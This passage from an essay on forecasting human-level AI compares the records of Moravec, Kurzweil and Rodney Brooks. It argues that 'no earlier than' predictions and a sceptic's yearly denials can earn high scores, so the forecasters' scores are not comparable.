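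If human-level AI arrives in 2029, they will have been wrong by at least sixteen years, a larger error than that of Moravec, who forecast 2040. They were right that brain science would not supply the software soon. But like Kurzweil, they believed brain science was an important route to that software, and developers then made rapid progress by building networks from scratch.

Rodney Brooks has kept a much more careful record than most forecasters on either side. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year without changing the wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up "pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic. In mid-2026, he settled seven more ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*,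 leaving 19 open.

Some of these were good predictions that went against common opinion at the time. He said driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and in 2025 Waymo, the leading service, operated in five. He said electric cars would not make up 30% of American sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

But most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than". In his table on robotics and AI, only five of the fourteen entries include a year by which something will happen. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if the event happens late or never happens. Delays therefore raise Brooks's score and lower Kurzweil's, so the two scores are not comparable.

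Brooks can be a generous grader too. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this, though he admits he had no idea what the new thing would be. Language models are a form of deep learning, so a volunteer who refused to accept an iPod as a computer embedded in jewellery would probably have marked the prediction false. Brooks also has a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that seem to have come earlier than he forecast but that he thinks fall short of what people promised.

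Human-level AI arriving in 2029 would count against his more distant predictions. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog would come no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people the way a six-year-old does would come after 2050. He could still argue that he was writing about robots, and that the AI might have no body.

If human-level AI arrived in 2029, the largest errors would be those of people who mostly gave no exact date. Moravec said that other researchers expected it to take centuries, and the experts at Kurzweil's Stanford conference estimated a hundred years on average, which would be about seventy years too late. However, Moravec and Kurzweil were both arguing against the experts whose views they reported. The pessimists of the 1970s also did well for a long time. Michie's respondents were right about 2014, when Moravec's first forecast was already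 28 years overdue.

A sceptic can build an excellent record simply by denying that AI is close. Someone could have predicted every year from 1956, when AI researchers held their founding workshop at Dartmouth, that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years. If it arrives in 2029, that person will have been right every year through 2018 and wrong for the next ten. That is 63 correct predictions out of 73, or 86%, the same score that Kurzweil gave himself.
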